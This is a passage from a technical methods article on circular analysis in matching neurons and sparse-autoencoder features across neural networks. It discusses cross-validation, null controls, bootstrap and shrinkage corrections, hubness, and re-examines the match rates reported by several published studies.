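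They specify a cross-validated procedure for semi-matching, their version of the row-maximum rule. They assign each unit its most correlated partner on the training stimuli, then average the correlations of those pairs on the test stimuli. Khosla and Williams had defined the same score without splitting the stimuli, as the average of the row maxima.

Their main results use soft matching, which lets a unit divide its weight among several partners, while each unit of the other network receives a fixed total. With equally large networks, it reduces to one-to-one matching. Longon and colleagues define this score as

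$$\max_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,r_{ij}$$

where *Pᵢⱼ* is the weight that unit *i* gives to unit *j*, and *rᵢⱼ* is the correlation on the data being scored. The formula has no separate training and test data. They report means over five folds for this score too, but neither in the main text nor in the appendix do they state whether they fitted *P* on the training folds, and the paper links to no code. A cross-validated version would find *P* from the training correlations and insert it, unchanged, into the sum of the test correlations.

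The difference matters because averaging over folds does not by itself remove inflation. If the researchers searched for the best *P* within each fold and scored it on that same fold, each search would use only a fifth of the data, and the scores of unrelated units would be inflated √5 (about 2.2) times as much as without folds.

Even so, selection cannot explain their clearest result. They trained pairs of small artificial networks on data with 64 known features and scored them on about 2 million data points that the SAEs had not trained on. Replacing neurons with SAE features sharply raised the soft-matching score in the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, bringing it close to 1 in the largest, but lowered it in the networks with 8. On a fifth of the data, about 410,000 points, the best of 64 unrelated candidates would score about 0.004 by chance.

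The margin is smaller for the real image networks that Longon and colleagues tested, a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, which they scored on 50,000 images. With 10,000 images in each fold, the best of 10,000 unrelated candidates would score about 0.04, and rare SAE features could exceed that. Any such inflation would tend to favour SAE features over neurons, because SAE features are more numerous and fire less often. SAE features scored higher than neurons in both layers of the transformer and in the deeper layer of the ResNet, but lower in the ResNet's middle layer. In the toy experiments, Longon and colleagues also matched features of an untrained SAE, which shows how much of an increase comes from having more units and sparser activations.

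They removed silent features using all the folds, including those used for scoring. In the toy experiments, they deleted a feature everywhere if it was silent in even one of the five folds, which removes most features that fire rarely. A feature expected to fire once per fold has about a 10% chance of surviving, and one expected to fire five times per fold has a 97% chance. In the real networks, the removed features made up less than about 3% of the total. Even if all of them would have scored zero, removing them could raise an average of 0.485 only to 0.50.

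Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, likewise average one-to-one match scores over five folds. In the main text, they describe finding the best mapping and then its correlation, but don't specify which folds supply the mapping. This matters less for one of their comparisons, in which they repeated the matching after applying a random rotation to the units of one network. The rotation keeps the information but replaces each unit with a blend of many. In ResNet18, the layer scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.72 before the rotation and from 0.15 to 0.58 after it. Both sets of scores came from a search for the best match, so much of the inflation should cancel in the difference. For vision transformers, the rotation made no detectable difference.

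### Partner agreement as a measure of reliability

Repeating the pairing also shows which individual matches to trust. The researcher splits the documents into two halves, pairs the units separately on each half, and checks whether a unit gets the same partner both times. If all 10,000 candidates are unrelated to the unit, the probability of this is 1 in 10,000. If one candidate instead has a true similarity of 0.3 to the unit, and each half contains 200 independent inputs, the pairing picks that candidate about 70% of the time on each half, so the two halves agree about half the time. Agreement is therefore strong evidence that the unit is more similar to that partner than to the others. With enough text, though, the halves can agree perfectly on a partner whose true similarity is only 0.1, so agreement cannot replace the held-out score.

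When the two halves of the data disagree about a unit's partner, one of them may still be right. If wrong choices scatter over thousands of candidates, the halves almost never agree by mistake, so the share of units on which they agree is about the square of the chance that a given half finds the right partner. Among similar units, 49% agreement implies that each half found the right partner about 70% of the time.

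Agreement between the training sets of K-fold matching is much weaker evidence than agreement between two separate halves, because the training sets overlap. In five-fold matching, the errors in an unrelated pair's scores on two training sets correlate at 0.75. A unit with 10,000 unrelated candidates then gets the same partner from both sets about 10% of the time, a thousand times as often as from two separate halves. A researcher who wants five separate matchings instead of two should match the units on each fold separately.

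Two halves of the data can disagree about a unit's partner even when the match is good. In the earlier example, B1 and B2 are almost equally similar to the unit, so two halves of 150 inputs each pick the same partner only 53% of the time, although choosing B2 lowers the similarity by just 0.03. A network with near-copies of a unit produces the same pattern. If a unit has a high held-out score but unstable partners, the researcher should check whether those partners also correlate strongly with one another.

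Keeping only the units matched to the same partner in both halves brings the selection problem back, because a pair is more likely to pass this check when noise has raised its score in both halves. In the example with 200 inputs per half and a counterpart whose true score is 0.3, the pairs that match a unit to its counterpart in both halves score about 0.33 on either half. A third set of documents, not used in the check, would give the correct 0.30. The same bias affects the cross-validated scores of units that kept one partner in every fold.

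*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) compares one-to-one pairings found at different points in training by their fraction of fixed points, the units to which both pairings give the same partner. The pairings approached their final form sooner in the early layers than in the later ones. The measure works equally well for pairings from two halves of a text. By chance, two random one-to-one pairings agree on one unit on average, however many units there are.

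Other forms of agreement can look similar but don't measure sampling error. To detect reliable matches, *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), which matches units of image generators with units of image classifiers and similar models, keeps two units only if each is the other's nearest neighbour. But both directions use the same correlation, so noise that raises it makes the pair more likely to match in both. In a table of pure-noise correlations between two networks of *N* units, each entry has a probability of 1/(2*N* − 1) of being the largest in both its row and its column, so about *N*/2 of the *N*² pairs pass. With 10,000 units in each network, about 5,000 units in each would have a mutual best match by chance, whereas only about one would get the same partner on two separate halves of the data.

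The overlap that Li and colleagues found between their row-maximum and one-to-one partners has the same limit, because both rules use the same table and are affected by the same errors in it.

Some methods instead can leave unreliable units out of the matching. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, match only a fraction of the units' total weight. They try many fractions and choose the one where the curve of total mismatch between matched units against the fraction bends most sharply. In a simulation, they compared two candidate networks with a reference network of 100 units. The first candidate had counterparts of all 100 units plus 60 noise units, and the second had 100 units, of which 80 were counterparts. Ordinary soft matching wrongly scored the second candidate higher, 0.415 to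 0.339, because it had to match the first candidate's noise units. The partial method scored the first candidate higher, 0.715 to 0.645.

In brain scans, the voxels this method dropped also tended to be those whose responses varied most when a volunteer saw the same picture again. This supports the choice of voxels, because repeat reliability is measured separately from the match score. The higher match score among the remaining voxels is weaker support, because the method keeps whatever matches best. To remove that bias, a researcher would use training data to choose the pairs and the fraction of voxels to keep, then score the pairs on test data.

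### Choosing pairs by weights

A researcher can avoid splitting the text by choosing pairs without it. *Model Merging* (2026) contrasts activation matching, which aligns units that respond alike over the data, with weight matching, which looks for the reordering of units that makes the two networks' weights overlap most. In a whole network, reordering one layer's units also reorders the next layer's inputs, so algorithms typically solve one layer at a time. Matching is simpler for SAEs trained on the same layer of the same network, because each feature's decoder direction, the vector it adds to the network's activations, can be compared directly across SAEs.

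The researcher can then score the pairs on all the activations without selection inflating the scores. If the claim is about new text, the activations should still come from text the SAEs were not trained on, because a feature can overfit its training data.

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li (2026) chose pairs by weights and then tested what the features do. The experiments use two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in three settings that differ in model, layer or SAE size. Each setting has five SAEs trained from different seeds. Li sampled 128 features from each SAE and matched them one-to-one with features of each of the other four by the cosine between their decoder directions, giving 2,560 pairs per setting.

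The test removes a feature's contribution from one layer, runs the later layers, and records the change in the model's output. It then does the same with the matched feature. A pair passes if

$$\frac{\sum\lVert \delta_{\text{match}}-\delta_{\text{first}}\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert \delta_{\text{first}}\rVert^2}\le 0.25$$

where δ is the change in output and the sums run over the images. The difference between the two changes may thus be at most half as large as the first change. Karl Li fixed this limit before measuring the three settings.

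| Setting | Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Same pairs on fresh images | Permuted pairs that pass, of 1,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 316 | 0 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,045 | 0 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE | 1,790 (70%) | 1,783 | 0 |

The first column of counts comes from 500 images that were not used to train any SAE. Another 500 fresh images gave nearly the same totals, as expected, since neither set was used to choose the pairs. For the last column, Li took 128 sampled features per setting, paired each with another sampled feature's match in three different arrangements, and scored these pairs on the fresh images. None of the 4,608 permuted pairs passed, whereas 54, 230 and 356 of the 512 correctly matched pairs of the same features did. The real pairs therefore passed because of the matching, not because the test was lenient.

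The test also required each feature to be active on at least eight scoring images. This rule could have leaked information, but every sampled feature met it, so it removed none.

Similar directions were not enough for a pass. Li made copies of the SAEs in which every decoder direction stayed the same but the parts that decide when each feature fires moved to other features. The pairs kept a decoder cosine of exactly 1, yet none of the 640 passed. A formula for the error at the edited layer shows why:

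$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

Here *c* is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations across the image, which measures how similarly they fire, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even with identical directions and equal strengths, ρ must be at least 0.875 for this error to be at most 0.25. A rule based on this error wrongly predicted the output test's result for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

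Matching by weights may select a partner that is not the closest in its effect on the network, so the match rate could be too low. Li checked this by fitting combinations of features from the second SAE on separate selection images, then testing them on the scoring images. In the setting with the smaller SAE, matching by weights had missed little. The single match passed for 1,790 pairs, compared with 1,795 for combinations of up to eight features and 1,852 for a weighted sum of all features.

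One follow-up shows why even repeated results need to be checked on new data. Karl Li looked for pairs where the layer-based prediction and the output test disagreed, and found eight where they disagreed in the same direction on both halves of the scoring images and both halves of the fresh images. On 250 further images, they still disagreed for only one of the eight pairs.

### When the weight similarity is the score

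If the reported score is the cosine similarity between the weights, holding out tokens doesn't change it, because the calculation doesn't use any tokens.

*Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) uses weight similarity in this way, aligning networks by weight matching and reporting the cosine between the aligned weights. Because the search is approximate, this cosine is a lower bound on the highest value that any reordering could give.

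A high best cosine can still be unremarkable, because the best of many unrelated directions also scores above zero. With 6,144 random directions, the closest to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.13 in 768 dimensions and about 0.44 in 64 dimensions. Unlike a split of the tokens, a null control with random or untrained directions can reveal this.

### Correcting the score by calculation

When there are too few recordings to split, a researcher can try to estimate the inflation and remove it. Methods for doing this make different assumptions, and a wrong assumption can do more harm than the inflation.

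The bootstrap estimates how much selection inflated the original score. The researcher resamples the documents, repeats the search on the resample, and subtracts the score of the pair chosen there on the original text from its score on the resample. The average difference over many resamples estimates the inflation, and subtracting it from the original score gives the corrected score. This assumes that a resample differs from the original text in the same way as the original text differs from unlimited text.

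The bootstrap estimate works well enough when there is a clear winner, because both the actual and the estimated inflation are near zero. It underestimates the inflation where it is largest, which is among equally good candidates. Errors in the original text rank these candidates falsely, and the bootstrap treats that ranking as real, so the candidates look less closely matched in the resamples than they were originally. For any number of exactly tied candidates with independent normal errors, the estimate is 1/√2, or 71%, of the actual inflation. With 150 inputs and 10,000 unrelated candidates, the bootstrap would lower the best score from 0.31 to about 0.09 instead of to zero.

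Each bootstrap resample leaves out about 37% of the documents. Scoring the chosen pairs on those documents avoids the circularity and makes the method a form of cross-validation with random folds.

Matching studies do use the bootstrap, but usually for another purpose, to compute intervals around their results. Karl Li resampled a set of 640 sampled features 2,000 times and obtained an interval of 9.6% to 14.2% around the pass rate of 12%. That interval describes the variation between features when the SAEs and images are fixed. Suvorikova and colleagues, and Delisle and Tan, also computed intervals, but they resampled documents.

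Shrinkage pulls each measured score towards what is typical. In its simplest form, one assumes that true similarities follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance τ², and that each measurement adds error with variance *s*². The corrected score is

$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(r-m)$$

If the assumed distribution is right, choosing the highest corrected score causes no inflation on average, because each corrected score already accounts for the chance that noise raised its measured value. But the true similarities in a row of a matching table are far from normally distributed. If a row has one counterpart with a similarity of 0.6 and 9,999 unrelated candidates, the variance of the true similarities is about 0.00004, while the error variance at 150 inputs is 0.007. The formula would shrink the counterpart's score from 0.6 to less than 0.01.

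A better model has two groups, unrelated pairs at zero and counterparts at some higher value. In the earlier example, 500 of the 100 million possible pairs are counterparts at 0.6. With this model and 150 inputs, any score clearly below about 0.43 shrinks almost to zero, and any score clearly above it moves almost to 0.6. The resulting match rate is 5%, which is correct, whereas the ordinary search gave 64% on the same inputs. The method works here because the model describes the example exactly. If the counterparts had a true similarity of 0.35, the same calculation would discard nearly 90% of them. In practice, the researcher has to estimate the groups from the table, which is difficult when features are rare and their errors are very uneven.

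Selective inference keeps the measured score but compares it with the scores the pair could get given that it beat every other candidate, rather than with all the scores it could get. If the errors are independent and normal with known size, the winner's score then follows a normal curve cut off below at the runner-up's score, and the researcher can estimate the true similarity by finding the value that best fits the observed score.

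This often works for a unit without a counterpart. With 150 inputs and 10,000 unrelated candidates, the top two scores are typically about 0.31 and 0.29, and the corrected estimate is about 0.01. In the three-candidate example from the start, where the top scores were 0.52 and 0.44, the estimate falls from 0.52 to about 0.50, still above the true 0.45. But if the runner-up had scored 0.51, the estimate would drop to about 0.11. The correction depends on how far the winner leads, so it cannot distinguish two good partners from two lucky ones. Near-copies cause such narrow leads, and their errors are not independent either. For one-to-one matching, the calculation is much more complicated because it has to condition on the whole pairing having beaten every other possible pairing.

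A permutation test that repeats the search, such as the one in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, accounts for selection with fewer assumptions, but it gives a significance level, not a corrected score. That test shifts all of one model's recordings together, which preserves each feature's persistence over time and the relations among features. The researchers also corrected for testing three pairs of models. Their recordings come from 81 half-episodes, enough for five folds of about 16 each, so K-fold matching could also provide the average similarity without new recordings.

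## What held-out tokens cannot correct

Scoring pairs on fresh text removes the sampling error that helped them get selected, but not the advantage of choosing among many candidates. Some units in the other network really do correlate with a given unit without being its counterpart, and a search through thousands of candidates will find the most similar one.

### Real similarity between unrelated units

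Two units can correlate because both respond a little more to rare words, to the start of a document or to technical prose. This incidental similarity would persist over unlimited text. If the true similarities of 10,000 candidates are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best candidate will have a true similarity of about 0.19, or 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, and measuring it on held-out tokens will give about the same value.

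In a finite sample, sampling error with standard error *s* adds to the true spread τ. With *c* as the multiplier for the number of candidates, here 3.85, the winner's two scores are on average

$$\text{selection score}\approx c\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2},\qquad \text{held-out score}\approx \frac{c\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}$$

| Effective sample size of each set | Selection score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
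| 500 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

With more text, the two scores converge to 0.19, not zero. The held-out score rises because a larger selection set makes it easier to identify the candidate that is truly most similar.

A spread of 0.05 is not extreme. If both networks represent the same 400 independent properties of the text, and each unit is a random mixture of them, the correlations between units have a standard deviation of 1/√400 = 0.05.

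Incidental similarity can produce a match rate that depends mainly on the size of the network. With unlimited text, and therefore no sampling error, 27% of the units in this example would have a match among 10,000 candidates at a threshold of 0.2, and 96% would have one among 100,000.

*SharedSAE* matched raw dimensions of the residual stream across four language models by best correlation over 300,000 positions. The residual stream is the running total that a transformer's layers read from and add to. The median best-match correlation was 0.13. With about 2,000 candidates, sampling error alone would produce a correlation that high only if the effective sample size were below about 700, so most of the correlation probably reflects real similarity.

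### Real and null networks, same and held-out data

Held-out scores can be well above zero without any correspondence, so a study still needs a null control. The control must be searched on the selection set and then scored on the scoring set, just as the real networks are. This gives four averages, one on each set for the real networks and one on each set for the control. In the following example, each network has 10,000 units, 2,000 of them have a counterpart with a true similarity of 0.6, and each set has an effective sample size of 1,000. The null control has the same incidental similarities but no counterparts.

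| | Selection data | Held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Real networks | 0.302 | 0.250 |
| Null control | 0.228 | 0.163 |

- **Real networks, selection minus held-out (0.052):** the selection inflation in the reported score.
- **Null control, selection minus held-out (0.065):** the selection inflation when no unit has a counterpart. It is larger because clear counterparts are almost free of inflation.
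- **Null control, held-out (0.163):** what a search gains from incidental similarity alone.
- **Held-out, real minus null (0.087):** the evidence for correspondence.
- **Selection data, real minus null (0.074):** the comparison available to a study without held-out data. Here it is 0.013 too small.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show why the control has to include the search for the best pair. They compare whole layers instead of units, and many studies that do this report the highest similarity over all pairs of layers. In unrelated simulated networks, this maximum rose as the number of layers grew from 2 to 128. Correcting each pair against chance and then taking the maximum still left some inflation. The inflation disappeared only when they also took the maximum over layer pairs within each random run.

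In real models, the correction changed a conclusion. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. Linear CKA, a common measure of overall similarity, correlated with the language models' capability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For a measure of whether two models agree on which inputs are close neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

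### What each null control keeps

A researcher can build the null control in several ways, and they do not measure the same thing.

Permuting the inputs of one network, as Gröger and colleagues do, destroys every real relation between the two networks, including the incidental ones. The held-out score after permutation is therefore zero on average. In the example above, a researcher using this control would attribute the whole 0.250 to correspondence instead of 0.087. Permutation controls well for sampling error but not for incidental similarity. Permuting single tokens also breaks up documents, which makes the sampling error look smaller than it is. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped samples need restricted permutations that preserve the groups.

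Kapoor and colleagues rotated one network's activations, which mixes the original units together but keeps the incidental similarity. Khosla and Williams used this control on image networks trained from different seeds and found that the original units matched better than the rotated ones.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, combined rotation with held-out scoring. They recorded the hidden activations of 12 language models on 627 sentences, chose each unit's partner on training sentences and measured the correlation on the others. The average held-out score was 0.27 for the original units and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference of 0.021 has a 95% interval of 0.016 to 0.027 and was positive for all 12 pairs of models. The original units therefore matter, but about 92% of the held-out score remains without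 them. A reader who saw only the 0.27 could not have known this.

Rotation is the right control for the claim that two networks learned the same units. It is too strict for the claim that they carry the same information, because it treats all shared information as chance. It also works poorly for rare features. A random mixture of thousands of rare features is active on nearly every token, so the rotated network lacks the chance overlaps between rare features that inflate the scores of SAE features.

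Untrained networks have the same architecture as trained ones and receive the same text, but have learned nothing. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) matched the units of image networks one-to-one at many widths. Two untrained networks scored higher than two trained ones at every width except the narrowest. One possible reason is that units with random weights mostly respond to a few broad properties of an image, such as brightness, so they resemble each other.

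A control can also omit the search, but this is correct only if the real procedure has no search either. The features in *SharedSAE* come from one dictionary that several models share, so each feature's counterpart is known in advance. Pairing them at random gave a correlation of about 0, which is a fair null for that dictionary. *SharedSAE* also pairs features from separately trained SAEs by best correlation, with a median of 0.45, and a null of about 0 would be far too low for those pairs. The 0.13 for raw dimensions does include a search, but through about 2,000 dense dimensions instead of 32,768 sparse features. A useful positive control is a pair of SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds, which reached 0.77, although this comes from a single pair of seeds.

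### Subtracting a baseline computed on the same tokens

Gurnee and colleagues combine the real and null scores into one number for each neuron, which they call excess correlation. For a comparison with one other network, it is

$$\text{excess}_i=\max_j r_{ij}-\max_j \tilde r_{ij}$$

where the second term is the best match after a random rotation of each layer in the other network. They compute both terms on the same tokens that they search, then average over the other networks. Nandan and colleagues use the same baseline.

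The subtraction works well for a unit without a counterpart. In the example with an effective sample size of 1,000, the unit's best match scores about 0.23 in both the real network and the rotated one. Subtracting removes the inflation and the incidental similarity, leaving an excess of about zero.

Selection barely inflates the score of a unit whose counterpart has a similarity of 0.6, because that counterpart is always selected. Subtracting the baseline of 0.23 still lowers the score to 0.37. About 0.07 of the baseline is selection inflation, which is almost absent from this unit's score. The other 0.16 is the incidental similarity of candidates that were not selected, which did not raise the score. A held-out baseline would leave out the 0.07 but still subtract the 0.16, giving 0.44.

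The excess is therefore useful for ranking units against chance, but it does not estimate similarity. In this example, an excess of 0.5 requires a correlation of 0.73, so a match rate that uses 0.5 as its threshold on the excess leaves out many pairs whose true correlation is above 0.5. With Gurnee and colleagues' 100 million tokens, sampling error contributes little to the baseline for neurons that fire often, so subtracting the baseline mostly removes the advantage of having many candidates.

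Their rotation is also only approximate. They multiply each layer's activations by a matrix of random normal numbers, so neurons with very large activations dominate every mixture. The mixtures then resemble each other, and the rotated layer has fewer distinct candidates than the real one.

Gröger and colleagues rescale the score instead of only subtracting:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-t}{1-t},\,0\right)$$

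where *t* is the score that only 5% of null runs exceed. If *t* were 0.23, a perfect match would keep its score of 1, whereas subtraction would lower it to 0.77. A pair at 0.6 would still drop to 0.48. The clearest report gives the held-out score and the null control's held-out score side by side, without merging them.

### Mutual best matches in models of growing size

Dravid and colleagues counted mutual best matches and asked how the count changes as models grow. For language, they paired models of similar size from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. These models had about 100 million to 30 billion parameters and 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The text was about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. Because models split text into tokens differently, the researchers averaged activations over the stretches between boundaries that both models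 share. For vision, they paired image generators with models that analyse images, using 50,000 generated images and networks of 40,000 to 600,000 neurons.

The count of matched pairs grows roughly as a power of the number of neurons, with exponents of about 0.5 to 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many pairs, so the matched share falls by 60%. The fits have *R*² around 0.99, but each uses only three to six points, and a power law nearly always fits three steadily rising points well. When the researchers required only that each neuron be among the other's top few matches, they found more pairs, but the exponent was still below 1. One family of vision models, DINOv3, showed no clear trend. The researchers suspect that extra constraints in its training changed how its neurons are organised.

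They do not report measuring the selected pairs on separate data. Their closest checks repeat the matching on different inputs. For one pair of language models, the set of matched neurons became more stable as the sample grew from 1,000 to 100 million tokens. For one pair of vision models, the number of matches levelled off by 50,000 images.

Comparing the matches found on real and generated images is more informative, because the two sets of inputs are separate. Between OpenCLIP and DINOv2, the generated images gave 93% as many matches as the real ones, and the overlap (shared matches divided by all matches found on either set) was about 0.8. These figures imply that about 86% of the matches on real images recurred on generated ones. Matches caused by sampling error would almost never recur, so it cannot explain most of these matches. Incidental similarity could still explain them, because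 it would recur across both sets.

Dravid and colleagues also tested one matched neuron on new data. The neuron responds to JavaScript in the Pile, and they used it to pick out JavaScript functions from a separate collection in six programming languages. It scored 0.98, where 1 is perfect recovery, compared with 0.09 for an unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript and 0.06 for random choice. This is good evidence that the neuron is selective, but the test does not measure how similar the neuron is to its partner.

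### Why the controls found so few pairs

If all the similarities were independent noise, mutual matching would still keep about *N*/2 pairs between two networks of *N* units, or 20,000 to 1 million pairs for the language models. As a control, Dravid and colleagues permuted the token positions of one model three times at each size. Only about 20 to 100 pairs remained, and the number did not grow systematically with model size. Untrained networks, with three seeds each, also gave few pairs and no trend with size. Even for the smallest models, these controls left at least 200 times fewer pairs than independent noise would produce.

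The likely reason is that the similarities are not independent. Nearest-neighbour searches often produce some points that are the nearest neighbour of unusually many others and some that are the nearest neighbour of none. *scikit-hubness* (2019) calls these hubs and antihubs. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) links hubs to asymmetric neighbour relations. If 1,000 neurons share the same best match, at most one of them can be its best match in return. A hub need not be meaningfully similar to anything. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) uses the term "nuisance hubs" for hubs that arise only from the geometry of high-dimensional data.

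Neurons that share a signal would create hubs even after permutation. Suppose a share ρ of every neuron's variance comes from one signal common to its whole network. By chance, network A's common signal will correlate slightly with each neuron of B, and this raises or lowers that neuron's score with all of A's neurons at once. The neurons of B that it raises most become hubs. For large *N*, the number of mutual pairs then grows roughly as

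$$N^{\,2(1-\rho)/(2-\rho)}$$

With ρ = 0, the number of mutual pairs grows linearly, as it does for independent noise. With ρ = 0.5, the exponent is 0.67, and two networks of 10,000 neurons would have roughly 200 mutual pairs instead of 5,000. At 40,000 neurons there would be about 500, still more than in the controls. Stronger common signals, or a few tokens on which many neurons have extreme activations, could reduce the number further. Counting how often each neuron in the control is another neuron's best match would show whether hubs are the cause.

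Hubs would also reconcile the results that Dravid and colleagues and Brown and colleagues got from untrained networks. If all the units in an untrained network follow a few broad signals, a one-to-one matching will have a high average correlation, but very few pairs will be mutual best matches.

The calculation also shows that a sublinear exponent alone is not a sign of learned features, since 0.67 lies within the range that Dravid and colleagues measured. Permutation noise does not explain their result, because the permuted counts did not grow. Incidental similarity still could, because permutation removes it and the permuted control therefore cannot rule it out. Untrained networks keep some of this similarity, but perhaps not in the same pattern as trained ones. A random rotation of one trained network would be a better test, but neither of their two controls uses one.

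Their simulation does not settle the matter either. They propose that the importance of features falls as a power β of their rank, and that only the most important features get clean neurons. The number of matches should then grow as *N*^(1/β), and they recovered this exponent by running the mutual matching on artificial activations. As they describe it, though, they created neurons only for features that the theory had already given some clean capacity, and the number of those neurons itself grows as *N*^(1/β). With β = 2 and a nominal size of 131,072 neurons, the simulation includes only about 363. Mutual matching returns about half of the neurons even from independent noise, and never more than all of them, so it would have produced nearly the same exponent however well or badly it identified the true partners.

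### Other texts, other seeds and later choices

Held-out documents usually come from the same collection as the selection documents, so they cannot show whether a match holds elsewhere. Code makes up about 12% of the Pile sample that Dravid and colleagues use to classify documents. Suppose two units agree perfectly on all other text but are unrelated on code, and each has the same average and spread on code as on other text. Their correlation is about 0.88 on both the selection set and the scoring set, but zero on code alone. A researcher can detect this by scoring the frozen pairs separately on each kind of text, and ideally also on a collection not used for selection.

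Held-out tokens also do not make up for having few networks. Gurnee and colleagues compare one network with four others trained from different seeds. If a neuron has a counterpart in all four, the 95% lower limit on its chance of having one in a further network is only 47%, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. For an average over thousands of neurons, the relevant uncertainty is how much the result varies between pairs of networks, and pairs that share a network are not independent. Five seeds allow only a rough estimate of this variation, which cannot be estimated at all from a single pair.

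Choosing the null control after seeing the held-out scores can bias a result, just as tuning a threshold on the scoring set can. In the four-cell example, the held-out score of 0.250 exceeds chance by 0.250 with permuted inputs and by 0.087 with a control that keeps incidental similarity. Both figures are correct, but someone who tried both controls and reported only the first figure would make the correspondence look almost three times as strong. Leaving out a model family that breaks the pattern would have a similar effect. Dravid and colleagues avoided this by publishing the DINOv3 result. Researchers should therefore fix the control and the list of models before they score the held-out text.

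## Judging published match rates

A reader can usually estimate from a paper's methods how much circular analysis could have raised its match rate, mainly by asking five questions.

1. What chose the pairs? Sampling error can favour a pair only if the researchers chose it by its activations, not by its weights.
2. What scored the pairs? New tokens, or a different quantity such as the effect of silencing a unit, avoid selection inflation.
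3. How many candidates did each unit have, and how many independent inputs? Together these give the ceiling on the inflation, the multiplier divided by √*n*.
4. How close does the threshold lie to the bulk of the scores? The closer it lies, the more a small bias moves the match rate.
5. What control did the researchers run? It should repeat the search, and for a claim about individual units it should also keep incidental similarity.

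The fourth question has a numerical answer if a paper gives its match rate at several thresholds. Let *R*(*t*) be the rate at threshold *t*. If selection adds *b* to every score near the threshold, the rate rises by about

$$b\cdot\frac{R(t-h)-R(t+h)}{2h}$$

where *h* is the distance to the neighbouring thresholds.

For the third question, the next table gives the ceilings for four studies that chose pairs by activations. The last column assumes that only one token in a hundred counts as an independent input.

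| Study | Tokens | Candidates per unit | Ceiling, all tokens independent | Ceiling, 1% independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues, GPT-2 medium | 100 million | 98,304 | 0.0004 | 0.004 |
| Nandan and colleagues | 5 million | 36,864 | 0.002 | 0.019 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 million | 589,824 | 0.005 | 0.048 |
| Lan and colleagues, Pythia models | 30,000 | 32,768 | 0.024 | 0.24 |

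The ceilings assume roughly normal activations, so they suit neurons better than SAE features.

### GPT-2 neurons on 100 million tokens

Gurnee and colleagues chose and scored partners on the same 100 million tokens, so their scores are circular. The effect is tiny for neurons that are active often. Even if the effective sample is only 1% of the tokens, circularity raises the score of a neuron without a counterpart by about 0.004. It adds almost nothing when a neuron's score exceeds the rotated baseline by 0.5, because the neuron's partner then scores far above any chance match.

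The 1,253 universal neurons in GPT-2 medium are 1.27% of the total, although the researchers give the rate as 1.23%.

The normal approximation is least reliable for the neurons that passed, because universal neurons tend to be active less often than others in their layer, with occasional very high activations. Most other neurons have a nearly normal distribution before the activation function. In the earlier example, a unit whose variance came almost entirely from ten tokens per million had a standard error of 0.13 on a million tokens. On 100 million tokens, such a neuron would fire about 1,000 times and the standard error would fall to 0.013, which is small compared with a threshold of 0.5. The error would be larger if the firings clustered in a few documents.

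Some matches may reflect a single position in the text. Among the universal neurons that looked like duplicates, Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 that respond to the token marking the beginning of a text. If all of them are in GPT-2 medium, they make up 8% of its universal neurons. Two neurons with very large activations on that token will correlate strongly, however they respond to the rest of the text. Testing on held-out documents would not reveal this, because those documents start with the same token. It is therefore worth checking whether a study left out the first token.

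The rate also differs between models for reasons other than the number of candidates searched. It was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, although both have 36,864 neurons and so equally many candidates. Gurnee and colleagues consider the possibility that larger models have fewer universal neurons, but the low rate in Pythia-160M shows that size cannot be the only cause. They also found more neurons with similar weights within GPT-2 small than within the other two models.

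Which networks a study compares can matter more than which tokens it uses. Each neuron in GPT-2 medium has four best-match correlations, one for each of the four models trained from other seeds. The highest and lowest of the four differed by 0.049 on average, and by 0.105 for universal neurons. If the four values are roughly normal, a range of 0.105 implies a standard deviation of about 0.05 between networks. Sampling error for a frequently active neuron would be below 0.001, even with a million independent inputs.

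### The same method on 5 million tokens

Nandan and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small with a twentieth of the tokens, a sample they call relatively small. They report match rates, averaged across models, at three thresholds and three points in training.

| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
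| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Between thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, the match rate in the last row falls by 8.92 points, or about 0.45 points for each 0.01. A bias of 0.01 near the middle threshold would therefore change the rate by about 0.45 points.

If only 1% of the tokens are effectively independent, the bias is at most 0.019, or 0.8 percentage points of match rate. The true match rate could then be as low as 4.9%, rather than the reported 5.71%. The threshold has a much larger effect. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 adds 5.6 points, and raising it to 0.6 removes 3.3.

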